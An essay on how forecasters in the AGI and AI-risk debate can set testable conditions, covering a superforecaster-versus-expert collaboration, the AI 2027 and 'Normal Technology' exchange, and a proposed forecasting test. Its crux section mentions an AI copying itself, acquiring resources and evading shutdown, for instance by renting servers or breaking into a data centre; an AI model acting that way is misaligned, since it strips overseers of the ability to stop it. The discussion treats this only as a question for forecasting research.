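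People on all sides of the debate question others' motives. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, who suspects that some company heads warn about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI, so he would gain from lighter regulation. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the optimists' views to a political ideology. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, thinks that optimists and pessimists differ mostly in temperament, and says he worries partly because he is "mildly depressed".

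Critics also have something to lose by changing their minds. Gary Marcus has published hundreds of posts, many about the limits of language models, and readers who follow him for that view might leave if he gave it up. He has reduced this problem somewhat by betting money in public, since a lost bet would be hard to explain away.

A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive for making it, but statements that help the speaker and that nobody else can check need outside evidence. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more trust. For example, Davis and Morgenstern helped write the paper announcing the defeat of their own Winograd challenge, and Barnett paid out on a bet he had not yet lost.

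### Disagreements that test scores can't settle

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over AGI is mostly philosophical. They divide people into "transformationalists", who think AGI will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They say the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and how technology develops in the long run. Computer science alone doesn't answer these questions, so they want historians, philosophers and others to count as experts too.

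Ray Kurzweil's theory of progress is hard to test. He accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he thinks a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. If language models stopped improving, he could say that the next technology was about to take over. Only a long pause would count against his theory, and he would need to specify how long it would have to be.

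But philosophical views can still imply dates. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that human thought would be advancing along "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He was wrong, which is evidence against extending a curve for a century. Results have also shifted people's broad views about the future, as the theorems shifted Aaronson's. Fisher and Severini are right that a benchmark score can't settle the dispute, but a long enough series of results can make one side's view of history much harder to believe.

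### Eight weeks of arguing about risk

Gardner and Tetlock proposed in 2011 that the two sides of a policy debate should state in advance what would make them say "I was wrong". They expected that a judge both sides trusted would be hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried something close to this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

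*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Eleven were experts worried about this, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Every two weeks, people from opposite sides met in pairs with a moderator and tried to summarise each other's views.

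Few participants changed their estimates much. The median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants. The fall was partly due to outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the two sides, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

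The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For each of 33 cruxes, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The others would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

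Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In their example of a good question, a worried person starts with an estimate of 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, which is more likely, the estimate rises only to 29.7%. The sceptics had even less room to move, because someone at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

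Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects turned out to be weak cruxes. Both groups already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A new mathematical proof is therefore unlikely to have changed many of these participants' minds about extinction.

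Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers is reasonable if they have seen new evidence, but a group whose members all wait for each other could keep the same view for a long time.

The wording of the METR question may also have led the two sides to forecast somewhat different things. An AI might avoid a shutdown by renting new servers whenever someone closed its account, or by breaking into a guarded data centre, which is far harder. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that worried participants pictured alarming cases when they read such questions, while sceptics pictured cases that qualified only on a technicality.

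Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the participants surveyed reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely gave up their original theory, but many better understood when it applied.

### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

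The *AI 2027* team had a similar exchange with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists from Princeton. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which also came out in April 2025, argues that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did, because people and institutions need time to adopt it. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, replied in AI Futures Project's "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", which disputes the essay's claims about slow adoption and "speed limits" on progress.

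In July 2025 members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise they failed. In November they published a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which sorts possible evidence rather usefully:

| Possible result | What the two teams said about it |
|---|---|
| AI beats experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Both thought it possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor said it would not show that jobs were easy to automate |
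| AI still can't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029 | Neither would be very surprised |
| Companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade | The normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful |

They defined "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. This is a stated condition with a deadline of about 2035. But nobody is designated to decide whether it has been met, and Narayanan and Kapoor had written two months earlier that people might not know whether AGI existed even after someone had built it. So by their own account, their clearest condition might never be settled.

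Months before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the joint essay named it as a test that AI might soon master. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore fairly discount GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score in 2026, because they gave their reason beforehand. They treat failures the same way. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they told readers not to count this as support for their view, and added that a new breakthrough shouldn't count against it.

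The remaining question, and the central one for Alexander, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that obstacles outside the laboratory would still slow everything down, but they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. In July 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* still called their framework correct "unless and until" such a break occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor have not said how much acceleration would count as one.

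Narayanan may also have set a condition whose deadline is near. A reader commenting on *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* recalls him saying that he would change his assessment significantly if a general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI agents now do a great deal of work for people, but without an agreed list of errands and an acceptable failure rate, each side can decide for itself whether the condition has been met.

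The other team named less evidence that would count against its theory. It treats some benchmarks of AI research as important evidence, and its members gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, up to four years later than their estimates in April. Forecasters can move dates like these a little every few months without ever having to say that their theory failed.

Both teams also expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. After AI's mathematical results in 2026, whether that forecast holds depends heavily on how "independently" is defined.

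The joint essay promised measurements that would help distinguish the two futures. In a comment below it, a reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, a question the workshop had failed to answer.

### Writing a condition that holds

These attempts suggest a short procedure:

1. Quote the claim, and get the person who made it to accept the wording.
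2. Fill in the task, the class of system, the deadline, the judge and what each side will believe afterwards.
3. Estimate how likely a pass is if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false. If the two figures are close, choose another test.
4. List the excuses that either side might want later, such as a leaked test or a near miss, and decide now which will count.
5. Publish all of this before anyone runs the test.

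One of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims can be tested this way. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think good teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander replies that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the limit. The claim remains undecided as of December 2026, because the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI had probably matched superforecasters, not that it had surpassed them.

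A condition for this claim might look as follows. Neither side has agreed to it, and the numbers are only suggestions.

| Part | Proposed terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Forecast 200 new questions about elections, wars and treaties, with an average Brier score at least 10% lower than that of trained human teams |
| System | Any AI system with web access, provided its makers fix the set-up beforehand and nobody edits its answers |
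| Deadline | All forecasts by 30 June 2027, and all questions resolved by 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | An organisation that both sides accept, which writes the questions and rules on the answers |
| Belief afterwards | If AI wins, Narayanan and Kapoor drop the claim that trained teams are near the limit. If it doesn't, Alexander gives that claim more weight |

The terms must specify which tools the human teams can use. Narayanan and Kapoor count skill with tools, including AI, as part of human ability. But a team that can consult the competing system can copy its answers, and then AI could never win by much. The teams should have polling averages and statistical software but no language models. AI could also copy, by looking up betting odds, so the judge should either choose questions that have no public market or show both sides the same odds. The answers can't be in the AI's training data,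 because the events haven't happened yet.

For the third step, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that trained teams are near the limit. AI might have a 5% chance of winning by this margin in 2027 if they are, and a 40% chance if they aren't, since even then it could need more time. An AI win would lower the reader's estimate from 50% to 11%, while a loss would raise it only to 61%. The original claim has no end date, so the judge would need to repeat the test with new questions each year.
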